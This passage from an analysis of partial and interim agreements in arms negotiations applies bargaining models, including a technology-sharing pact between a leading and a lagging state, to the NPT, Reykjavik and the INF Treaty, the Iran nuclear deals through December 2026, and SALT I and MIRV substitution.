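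Most people started with single items anyway. Bochet and colleagues advise against this, because after one trade the sides no longer know how much they can still gain, and bundling works less well. Their advice conflicts with the rule of taking easy issues first, but the two address different kinds of uncertainty. Starting with an easy issue can help when one side has misjudged how much the other needs a particular deal. A package is more useful when nobody knows on which issues a deal is possible.

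People may also keep an issue out of the talks to control it themselves. *The Choice of the Agenda in Labor Negotiations* (2005) reports an experiment in which participants could bargain over both wages and employment, or over wages alone, leaving employment to the firm. Most chose wages alone because they valued having authority over a decision, even though this produced less in total. A government may similarly want to keep a prized weapons programme out of negotiations to retain authority over it.

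### Giving up one technology for help with another

Stafford and Trager, who had transformative AI in mind, modelled a pact in which a leading state and a lagging state trade across issues. Each state can fund research, which produces basic discoveries at random but can also cause accidents that harm both states. One of the discoveries will eventually prove to be a decisive breakthrough, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period.

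Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Every time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the pact, they race from then on. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

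When basic discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would race no matter how far behind it was, the pact may work only at certain distances. In one example, research has a 40 percent chance of success in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 point a period and the loser loses 4. Both sides keep the pact only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of overtaking the leader is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. Higher stakes can make an agreement easier. If the loser lost only 1 point instead of 4, the pact would fail at any distance, because the leader would rather race than share.

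Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate, which avoids a commitment problem that arises if the leader only pays the laggard to stay out. With payment alone, the gap would grow with every discovery, and the leader could stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier, so the deal can fail from the start. The pact to share technology can survive some secrecy, because a laggard has little to gain from hidden research if success is many periods away or accidents are severe.

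Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology, but many other states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. From late 1967 the two governments revised the draft to promise access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Several of the objectors were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade, which gave the two governments a reason to offer them something in return for giving up that option.

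Whether this was really a trade is disputed. One historian Stafford and Trager cite argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it shared technology with some that never signed. Offering civilian help may also have been risky. Some studies find that states receiving it were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme. A leader copying this bargain would need to share technology that does not help the laggard develop the technology it is being asked to give up.

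### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

In October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, brought a package of proposals to a summit with President Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik. Part of it came from a plan for abolishing all nuclear weapons that he had published that January. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the Soviet General Staff wrote the plan, and its first stage would have halved both sides' strategic forces and removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev tied these two cuts to a third issue, missile defence. The United States would have to stay for ten years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and confine its Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, to the laboratory.

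Reagan and Gorbachev tentatively agreed to limit each side to 6,000 strategic warheads and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 intermediate-range warheads elsewhere. But Reagan refused to confine missile defense testing to the laboratory, and Gorbachev would not sign the rest without that limit, so they left without an agreement.

In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan called Gorbachev's package a major step backward and described its focus as "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative". At their first summit, in November 1985, both leaders had agreed to speed up work on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles, so Gorbachev had tied an issue already moving toward a separate deal to the rest of the package.

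Missile defence was the issue in this package on which neither side would accept the other's terms. Gorbachev had a military reason to link it to the strategic cuts, since American defences could more easily stop a smaller Soviet force. He linked it to missiles in Europe mostly for leverage, so that link was easier to drop.

The pressure to stop tying missile cuts to the Strategic Defense Initiative came from inside the Soviet Union. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, argued for dropping the link at a Moscow forum in February 1987. He thought the Initiative would never work against a determined attacker. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, sent Gorbachev a long memorandum on a recent visit by prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington,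 calls the memorandum the most powerful argument for "untying the package". On 28 February Gorbachev proposed concluding a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles without delay.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington in December 1987, fourteen months after the Reykjavik summit. It went further than the terms they had discussed at the summit, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based.

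The two sides had no other issue to trade on, so the Soviet Union made most of the concessions within this one. It destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The History News Network reports that the Soviet Union also gave up the new Oka missile, which the Soviet military considered too short-ranged to fall under the treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton call the treaty hugely unequal, but Soviet leaders thought it served their interests. It removed the American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, which Gorbachev had described as "a gun pressed to our temple".

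The issues left out had different outcomes. In 1989 Gorbachev's government stopped insisting on a prior agreement on missile defences, and in July 1991 the two sides signed a strategic arms treaty with the same 6,000-warhead ceiling they had discussed at Reykjavik. They never agreed on new limits for missile defences, and the 1972 treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. If Gorbachev had kept insisting on settling all the issues together, the dispute over missile defences might have prevented an agreement on the missiles in Europe.

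This supports Heifetz and Ponsati's case for separating issues, though other things also changed in those fourteen months. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, who needed a success, and military spending was straining the Soviet economy. The easier issue was also settled first once each agreement could take effect on its own, as Busch and Horstmann predict. But their explanation fits badly. In their model, a side concedes early to show that it needs the next deal less than its opponent believes, and Gorbachev's concessions looked like those of a leader who needed a deal more.

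The two governments' mistake was to make every agreement depend on one they could not reach. Negotiating the issues as a package was still useful, because it showed each government how far the other would go on each kind of missile, which they could use once they had separated the issues.

### "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed"

Negotiators often adopt this rule at the start of talks, and the case for it rests on trades like X for Y. If side 2 gives up X and the agreement takes effect immediately, side 1 can keep its 10 points and still push for half of Y, which would leave side 1 with 12 points and side 2 with 5. Under the rule, side 2 can concede early without that risk. Some negotiators add that the sides can reopen a settled issue to break a deadlock on a later one. Busch and Horstmann's model doesn't include reopening, and they suggest that both sides may do better by ruling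 it out.

A drawback of the rule is that a minor dispute can delay a major agreement. Suppose the sides have agreed to trade X for Y, which is worth 10 points to each, but a remaining issue worth 1 point to each will take two more years to settle. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, waiting to settle both together is worth 11 × 0.81, or 8.9 points, to each side. Making the main trade now and settling the small issue later is worth 10 + 0.81, or 10.8. The rule also gives the side that cares less about the deal a reason to keep one issue open, because the other side will concede more to settle it.

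A negotiator can avoid most of these drawbacks by applying the rule only where it is needed. X and Y belong together because each concession is made in return for the other. Strategic missiles and missile defences belong together if a limit on one is dangerous without a limit on the other. The sides can settle an issue separately if it has neither kind of link, as governments did when they split biological weapons from chemical weapons (see "Judge whether a first deal leads to a second"). They can also settle part of an issue and save the rest to trade later. This can be worthwhile even when they could settle the whole issue now, because a side that takes everything it wants today may have nothing to offer when the harder issue comes up.

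## Check what each side will have left to bargain with

If the talks that follow an interim deal fail, each side can usually keep what the deal gave it, so the deal becomes the fallback, or disagreement point, for the next round. An interim deal that looks fair can therefore tilt the final settlement toward one side. It can also use up concessions that one side will need to offer later.

### How an interim deal shifts the final one

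Suppose two sides can share any gains that satisfy u1 + 2u2 ≤ 12, where u1 is side 1's gain and u2 is side 2's. Each point for side 2 then leaves two fewer for side 1. If the sides start from zero and settle everything at once, Nash's rule gives the division with the largest product of gains, which is 6 points for side 1 and 3 for side 2.

Now suppose they first settle a few easy issues, and each gains 2 points. That uses up 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 of the 12. Nash's rule now maximises (u1 − 2)(u2 − 2), so side 1 gains another 3 points and side 2 another 1.5. The final result is (5, 3.5) instead of (6, 3), so side 1 ends up a point worse off even though the first step gave both sides the same gain.

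In this example, an interim deal worth d1 to side 1 and d2 to side 2 leaves side 1 with a final total of 6 + (d1 − 2d2)/2 points. Side 1 ends up with less than 6 unless it gains at least twice as much from the interim deal as side 2 does. With interim gains of 2 and 1, the final result is again (6, 3). The result is also (6, 3) if the interim deal lapses when the talks fail, because both sides then fall back to zero. This is why negotiators argue so much about whether interim concessions are reversible.

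The step-by-step condition in economist Ehud Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) rules out this kind of shift. It requires the same final outcome whether the sides bargain over everything at once or first divide a smaller set of gains by the same rule and continue from there. Nash's rule fails this condition, as the example shows, but equal-gain division meets it. Bargaining over everything at once gives each side 4 points, since 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. If the sides start from (2, 2), each gains 2 more and they reach (4, 4) again, because equal steps add up to equal totals. Dividing gains in any other fixed proportion meets the condition for the same reason.

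The drawback is that the sides must agree on how to compare their gains. If side 2 counted in units half as large, its numbers would double, and equal division would give each side 6 points. In the old units, side 2 would get 3 points instead of 4. Nash's rule gives the same deal in either unit. Firms can compare gains in money, but governments have no common unit for a missile limit and a trade concession. Governments could still fix a proportion at the start and apply it at every step. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* adds that, under a proportional rule, the sides can find an interim improvement without changing the final outcome, even if they do not yet know whether more gains will become available.

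### How much to hold back

The other danger is that the sides settle so much now that they have nothing to trade later. In *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Acharya and Ortner (2013) modelled this with two issues, X and Y, on which the sides again have opposite priorities. Each side values its less important issue at a fraction r of its more important one. If r is 0.5, for example, X might be worth 10 points to side 1 and 5 to side 2, while Y is worth 5 to side 1 and 10 to side 2.

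The sides can settle X now, but Y becomes available only later, with probability p in each round. They cannot commit in advance to a division of Y. In each round, a randomly chosen side makes an offer, which may cover only part of X.

If they settle all of X immediately, they will later split Y about evenly. If they save some of X, side 1 can take the saved part in return for giving up most of Y. The price is the wait. The sides hold part of X back when

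p − ((1 − δ)/δ) × (2r²/(1 − r²)) > 0,

and the share they hold back is rδ/(2 − δ).

With δ = 0.95, r = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the first expression is about 0.26, so the two sides settle about 55 percent of X now and save 45 percent to trade later. When Y arrives, side 1 takes all of the saved part and side 2 gets an average of 95 percent of Y. The second round is then worth 14.3 points to the two sides together, compared with 7.5 if they had settled all of X at the start. Allowing for the wait, the extra 6.8 points are worth about 5.8 today, while settling the saved part of X immediately would have been worth at most 4.5.

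They save no more than 45 percent because at that point side 1 is willing to give up all of Y whenever side 2 makes the offer. Saving more of X would get side 2 less. Only one number changes at a time in the table.

| Situation | Share of X settled now | Share held back |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 55% | 45% |
| Less patient sides (δ = 0.8) | 67% | 33% |
| Y twice as large as X | 10% | 90% |
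| Y unlikely to arrive soon (p = 0.03) | 100% | 0% |
| Similar priorities (r = 0.9) | 100% | 0% |

Sometimes the sides cannot divide the first issue. Acharya and Ortner (2012), an earlier version of the paper, covers this case. With the example's numbers, the sides would then leave X completely unsettled until Y arrived.

If the sides could commit now to a later division of Y, they would bargain over both issues together and settle all of X immediately. The weaker the promises they can make, the more of X they need to leave unsettled. Two hostile governments may need to leave a lot of it unsettled, even where two firms with an enforceable contract may not need to leave any. In the model, however, the only drawback of waiting is delay. If X is a limit on something dangerous, leaving 45 percent of it unsettled also leaves some of the danger in place, and the negotiator has to weigh that against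 the better trade.

### When a concession makes the other side stronger

Some concessions also improve the other side's chances in a fight. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states dividing territory. Each year, state 1 demands a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner takes all the territory, and each state's odds of winning depend on how much it held the year before. State 1 cannot commit to stop demanding more once it is stronger.

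Suppose each state starts with half the territory, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. A war would cost state 2 as much as the whole territory yields in a year, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. State 1 then demands another 1 percent of the territory every year. State 2 always gives way, because 1 percent is not worth a war, and after 50 years it has nothing left. If territory did not affect the odds of winning, state 1 would take 10 percent in the first year and then stop. State 2's fear of later demands makes it concede less each time, but it still concedes every year until it has no territory.

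The demands stop earlier if extra territory adds little to a state's strength. If another 10 percent of the territory raises the chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, state 1 ends up with 70 percent. If the effect is more than proportional, the state that starts ahead eventually takes nearly everything.

In these examples there is no war, because state 1 can always find a demand just small enough for state 2 to accept. War becomes possible if the sides cannot divide the stakes finely enough, or if a small concession causes a large jump in military strength. One state must also be dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than accept the present division permanently. In Fearon's model, this happens when power is moderately out of balance. If one state is overwhelmingly stronger, the other has so little left that neither wants to fight over it.

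Suppose each state holds half the territory, but state 1 has a 65 percent chance of winning a war. Each state's losses from a war, spread over time, would equal 10 percent of the territory's value. After those losses, state 1 can expect 55 percent from fighting and state 2 can expect 25 percent, so both would prefer a lasting split of 60 to 40. But suppose the land that state 1 wants contains a mountain pass that would raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. Once state 1 held the pass, state 2 could expect nothing from a war, and state 1 could demand the rest of the territory. State 2 therefore fights now, while it still has a 35 percent chance of winning.

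The crash programme in the first section had a similar cause, except that there A's strength was going to grow anyway. Here the concession itself causes the shift, so the sides may be able to avoid the war by trading something else. A government can pay money in instalments and stop if the other side raises its demands. It cannot do the same with a mountain pass. (Fearon's 1998 argument that sides haggle harder over deals they expect to last belongs to "Recognise when to refuse a partial deal".)

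### Iran and the freeze of 2013

In its nuclear negotiations, Iran wanted relief from economic sanctions, and other governments wanted limits on its uranium enrichment. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. Makovsky, Hannah and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reversal of Fortunes* that about three-quarters of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it reaches 3.5 percent, so even a stock of reactor fuel is a bargaining asset.

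Iran suspended enrichment under deals with Britain, France and Germany in 2003 and 2004. Neither deal lasted much more than a year. *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (Acton, 2026) blames vague wording. In 2003 the sides disagreed over whether Iran could still make centrifuge parts and the gas that centrifuges enrich. In 2004 Iran promised to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans thought this meant that Iran would give up enrichment permanently, but Iran disagreed.

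The next deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), was more precise. Iran and the E3/EU+3 (Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the United States) agreed on a six-month first step, which they could renew while they negotiated a comprehensive settlement. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, and agreed to dilute half of its 20 percent stock and keep the other half as oxide for reactor fuel. It also stopped adding centrifuges, halted the main work on its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, and gave inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants. It could still enrich uranium up to 5 percent and continue its existing research.

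In return, Iran got relief worth about $7 billion, according to the White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program*. This included $4.2 billion of Iran's own oil revenue, which the six powers would release in instalments as Iran complied, and about $1.5 billion from suspending sanctions on cars, petrochemicals and precious metals. Iran still couldn't freely use most of its $100 billion in foreign reserves. The White House expected the restricted total to grow, because nearly $15 billion of new oil revenue would go into restricted accounts over the six months. If Iran broke the deal, the United States could revoke the relief.

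In Acharya and Ortner's terms, sanctions relief was issue X, which mattered more to Iran, and lasting nuclear limits were issue Y, which the sides were not yet ready to settle. The six powers granted a small part of the sanctions relief and kept the rest to trade for lasting nuclear limits.

Critics thought they had still given up too much. Mark Dubowitz, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Canadian parliamentarians that Iran had been four to six months from a balance-of-payments crisis when the Obama administration eased the pressure, according to openparliament.ca. In testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2014) disputed that the relief was small and easy to reverse. Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, were more concerned about the uranium. In an article on the Hoover Institution's website, they pointed out that Iran could add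 to its low-enriched stock as long as it reduced it again by the end of the six months, so it would have extra material during most of the follow-up talks. According to the Belfer Center's summary of their argument, they also thought that enrichment governments had previously condemned as illegal had become a baseline.

The White House defended the deal by arguing that without one, Iran could start thousands more centrifuges, fuel the Arak reactor and accumulate more than a bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20 percent. American leverage could also shrink, because other countries might stop enforcing sanctions if they thought the United States was refusing a diplomatic solution. Kahl (2013), in *Examining Nuclear Negotiations*, similarly warned Congress against using the sanctions to hold out for a maximalist deal.

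The relief helped Iran. According to the Washington Institute, its car production rose from 740,000 in 2013–14 to 1.09 million a year later, still well below the earlier peak of 1.65 million. But Iran still wanted the remaining sanctions lifted. The Arms Control Association records that both sides took on further commitments when they extended the deal in July and November 2014, and that they reached a fuller agreement in July 2015. If the six powers had given up most of their leverage, Iran would have had little reason to accept tighter limits.

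The critics were right that the interim deal set a baseline. It called for the final settlement to include a "mutually defined enrichment programme", so the six powers could no longer easily insist that Iran give up enrichment. How much they lost depends on whether Iran would ever have agreed to stop enriching for good, and the collapse of the 2004 deal suggests that it would not have.

### The 2015 agreement and the snapback

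The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action allowed Iran to enrich uranium within limits. Its 159 pages set out those limits, how inspectors would check them and what sanctions relief Iran would get. Despite its name, it was a partial agreement by the definitions used here. It left out Iran's missiles and support for armed groups, and many of its limits were due to expire (see "Settle who must join, how long the deal lasts and how it ends").

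Western governments could have permanently lost their leverage by lifting the UN sanctions, because Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them. The "snapback" procedure prevented this. A party that believed Iran had seriously broken the agreement could notify the UN Security Council. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions alone, so Iran could not count on keeping its interim gains if it broke the deal.

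Critics argued that time still favored Iran. Dubowitz (2016) told Congress that the limits were temporary and reversible and gave Iran a "patient pathway" to a nuclear weapons capability, while sanctions relief helped it avoid a severe economic crisis. This resembles Fearon's problem, in which a concession strengthens the other side before the next round of bargaining. The agreement's defenders reply that it worked while it lasted. Acton notes that the US director of national intelligence publicly judged that Iran was complying three months before President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

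The snapback protected the other parties if Iran broke the agreement, but Iran had no similar protection if the United States left. When the United States withdrew, it regained the pressure of its own sanctions, which it could reimpose without the Security Council. Iran responded by exceeding the limits and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than anything it had in 2013. Both sides then had more to threaten each other with than before, and the nuclear danger was greater. Kahalzadeh (2025) argues that the agreement was fragile because Iran's recovery excluded American business, and that a new one needs powerful groups in both countries with a stake in trade.

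In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Iran then stopped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, from visiting the bombed sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany started the snapback, shortly before their right to use it expired, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. The three governments could no longer threaten to use it. They could offer to lift the sanctions again, but that would take a new Security Council vote, which the United States could veto. Iran had lost much of its capacity to enrich, but it still had its enriched uranium, and inspectors could no longer check where it was.

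### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The closure gave Iran something new to bargain with, and the United States gained a bargaining asset of its own by blockading Iranian ports. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April. On 17 June, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026).

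The memorandum gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal, or longer if both agreed. Arab News' *US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) required the United States to start lifting its blockade and to allow Iranian oil exports immediately. It also promised Iran the use of its frozen funds. Iran would use its "best efforts" to provide safe passage through the strait, free of charge for 60 days, and would keep its nuclear programme at the "current status quo", which the memorandum did not define. The sides left enrichment for the final deal, and talks on that deal would begin only once the ceasefire, the reopening of the strait and the economic relief were under way.

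In 2013 the six powers released most of the money gradually, in return for specific nuclear steps that inspectors could check. In 2026 much of the relief came before any new nuclear limit. Makovsky and colleagues, writing for a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, estimated that the relief could be worth $100 billion to $200 billion in the first year. They argued that Iran could now drag out the talks without making real concessions, and that the memorandum had nothing like the snapback.

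Their estimate assumed that the relief would last and that Iran would recover much of its frozen funds. They valued its oil exports at up to $70 billion a year, which makes the initial 60-day waiver worth at most about $11.5 billion. They also conceded that the United States had not yet taken any irreversible step and could walk away. The United States still had a great deal to trade, because the full removal of sanctions and a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion depended on a final deal.

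JD Vance, the US vice president, denied that Iran was getting one-sided benefits. In Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy uranium stocks, cap missiles* (2026), he said the final deal would achieve all three of those aims. The memorandum committed Iran only to discuss enrichment and to settle what would happen to its uranium stock, and it did not mention missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* supported the memorandum because bombing could not eliminate Iran's ability to build a weapon. Acton thought the text was dangerously vague but still preferred carrying it out to resuming the war.

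The memorandum's vagueness led to its collapse within a month, over the strait rather than uranium. WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) explains that Iran thought the text let it manage shipping and perhaps charge tolls after 60 days. The United States thought the strait should be open to everyone, and set up another route along the coast of Oman. Iran attacked ships that used it, and the United States responded with air strikes. In July, the United States restored the blockade and withdrew the permission to export oil. The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* reports that Iran maintains the United States broke the agreement first by opening a route outside Iranian control.

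The critics' main prediction, that Iran would take the relief and stall on the nuclear issue, was never properly tested. Relief was easier to reverse than they had feared, although the United States could not recover money from oil Iran had already sold. Fearon's model fits the dispute over the strait better. Control of the strait would have strengthened Iran in every later negotiation. It is also hard to divide, because a second route outside Iran's control would remove much of the value of controlling the first. Each government therefore had a reason to fight over what looked like a minor question about shipping lanes. But unclear wording may explain the collapse just as well, since each side could believe the other had already accepted its terms.

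### The position in early December 2026

The 60 days ended on 17 August without a final deal. Boxerman reported in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* that each government was by then betting it could endure the economic strain longer than the other. Iran had also increased its demands. On 8 August it published a plan for reopening the strait that required the United States to lift its blockade and sanctions, pay reparations, release frozen assets and withdraw its forces from around Iran. In June it had accepted that some of these steps would come later, as part of a process leading to a comprehensive deal.

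Iran had hoped to use the November congressional elections to pressure Trump. The Republicans lost, and Vance blamed the war, but with the elections over, Trump had less reason to hurry. On 12 November he said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiation (Global Times, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). He said the United States could earn Iran's trust either by meeting its seven demands or by taking confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks on them (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). American officials were refusing to make concessions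 just to start talks. Iran was thus using the expired memorandum as a starting point for its demands, even though neither side was still carrying it out.

Neither government had a clear advantage. The United States was still blockading Iran's ports, and an Iranian naval commander said five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with about 120 a day before the war. Iran also still had its enriched uranium. In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where it believed Iran was storing the uranium, and asked for access to count the material.

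## Check where the competition will go instead

A limit on one weapon frees money, factories and engineers, and a government may use them to build another weapon that the deal doesn't cover. If the other weapon is dangerous enough, this substitution can make a partial deal worse for both sides than no deal, even if both fully comply.

### How much substitution a deal can stand

Suppose a limit removes one unit of activity x that was adding 1 point of danger. A share s of the freed effort moves to activity y, where all of that effort would add 1.5 points. Danger then changes by 1.5s − 1. It falls by 0.25 if half the effort moves, stays the same if two-thirds moves, and rises by 0.2 if four-fifths moves.

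More generally, a limit on x lowers danger when

s < (danger of x) / (danger of y),

with both dangers measured per unit of effort. If y is less dangerous than x, the limit helps even if all the effort moves.

Substitution also makes the break-even rule stricter. Without it, the deal that would halve a danger of 4 percent a year is worth signing if it slows progress towards a full settlement by less than half. If half the freed effort moves to an activity 1.5 times as dangerous, three-quarters of the improvement disappears and the danger falls only to 3.5 percent. The deal is then worth signing only if it slows progress by less than an eighth.

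The share s includes only effort that moves to y because of the limit, not growth in y that would have happened anyway, so a negotiator needs to forecast y both with and without the deal. Suppose a defence ministry would build 100 units of y without the limit and 130 with it, and the limit frees enough effort to build 60 more units. Then s is 30/60, or 0.5.

A negotiator can roughly estimate s even if a rival won't share its forecasts. s is likely to be high if the same design bureaus and factories could make both weapons, or if y does the same job as x and is ready to build. After the 1963 test ban, for example, nuclear tests moved underground (see "Judge whether a first deal leads to a second"). The best evidence may be what a government did the last time it stopped building x for its own reasons.

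Occasionally s is negative. If a government builds y mainly to defeat x, a limit on x should reduce its need for y.

### The Interim Agreement of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the treaty limiting missile defences. Its five-year freeze on strategic missile launchers covered silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. The United States could increase its submarine tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

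The United States was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. MIRVs make a surprise attack more tempting because an attacker can destroy more missiles than it fires. If each side has 100 missiles in silos and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, an attacker with one warhead per missile destroys only 50 silos by firing all 100 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 silos by firing 20. Effort spent on MIRVs could therefore add much more danger than the same effort spent on launchers.

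In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) used American archives to trace why the agreement left out MIRVs. President Lyndon Johnson approved the programme in 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, and the first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Johnson might have accepted a ban in talks that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks for more than a year. The delay mattered because a ban had to come before either side finished testing. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but nobody could count the warheads on a deployed missile without inspecting it. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven tests of its land-based version and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

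Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted both sides to "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. He warned that leaving a weapon out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to offer the plan. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were counting on MIRVs to restore American superiority.

In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment, but not on testing, without inspections. The Soviet terms allowed the tests that the Soviet Union had not yet done, and the American terms allowed the United States to produce the MIRVs it nearly had ready. Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American terms to fail. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's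 *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), thinks hard-liners in both capitals were avoiding a ban. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have accepted Smith's plan.

That June John McCloy, who chaired a presidential advisory committee on arms control, warned Nixon that a MIRV ban might not be negotiable later if it were separated from the rest of the package. The first American MIRVs went on alert in August. In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev not to test land-based MIRVs while the United States kept the ones it had, and Brezhnev refused. The Soviet Union began testing that summer and deploying the following year. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side, which left both room to add more.

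American critics had been more worried about launchers, because the agreement allowed the Soviet Union more of them. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, proposed an amendment asking that any later treaty not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The White House backed it, according to *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018). The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 and then approved the agreement by 88 to 2.

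Jackson's amendment pushed the next round towards equal numbers, but not necessarily lower ones. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 missiles and bombers each, when the United States had about 2,100 in service. The amendment also ruled out some trades. Early in 1974 Kissinger had offered to accept a larger Soviet total in return for a lower Soviet limit on MIRVs. Brezhnev turned him down, but a treaty on those lines would have conflicted with the amendment anyway.

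### Was the warhead growth coming anyway?

The table gives rounded estimates for the end of each year. The warhead columns include bombs and missiles carried by bombers.

| | US missile launchers | US warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 5,000 | 1,270 | 2,000 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 7,900 | 2,050 | 2,600 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 10,800 | 2,410 | 4,500 |
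| 1979 | 1,710 | 10,800 | 2,390 | 6,700 |

The Soviet warhead figures come from Norris and Cochran (1997), *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. They assumed that each missile carried as many warheads as it could, or as many as treaty rules counted, so the true numbers may be lower. The number of Soviet launchers kept rising after 1972 because the freeze let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction.

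At first this looks like substitution on a huge scale, and Kieninger concludes that the agreement spurred the arms race. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. A freeze on launchers also gives each side a reason to make each launcher more capable. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, attributes the growth in the number of Soviet land-based warheads to MIRVs, which the 1972 agreement did not restrict.

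But for the United States, the timing makes substitution an unlikely explanation. The country had not added a silo since 1967, and *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, acknowledged there were "no plans or prospects" for more land-based launchers. The freeze therefore released almost no American effort for use elsewhere. The number of warheads on American missiles, excluding bombers, grew by about 780 a year in the three years before the agreement and about 590 a year in the five years after.

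The Soviet case is harder to judge. Krepon says the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, so the freeze may have freed a lot of effort for other uses. But the CIA had detected signs of a Soviet MIRV programme by June 1969, three years before the freeze. The American talking points also conceded that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, which was hostile to the agreement, accused the Soviet Union of using it to legitimise a build-up already under way.

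Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might have ended up with more warheads. By Norris and Cochran's figures, its largest missile could carry ten, so 100 more of them could have added 1,000 warheads.

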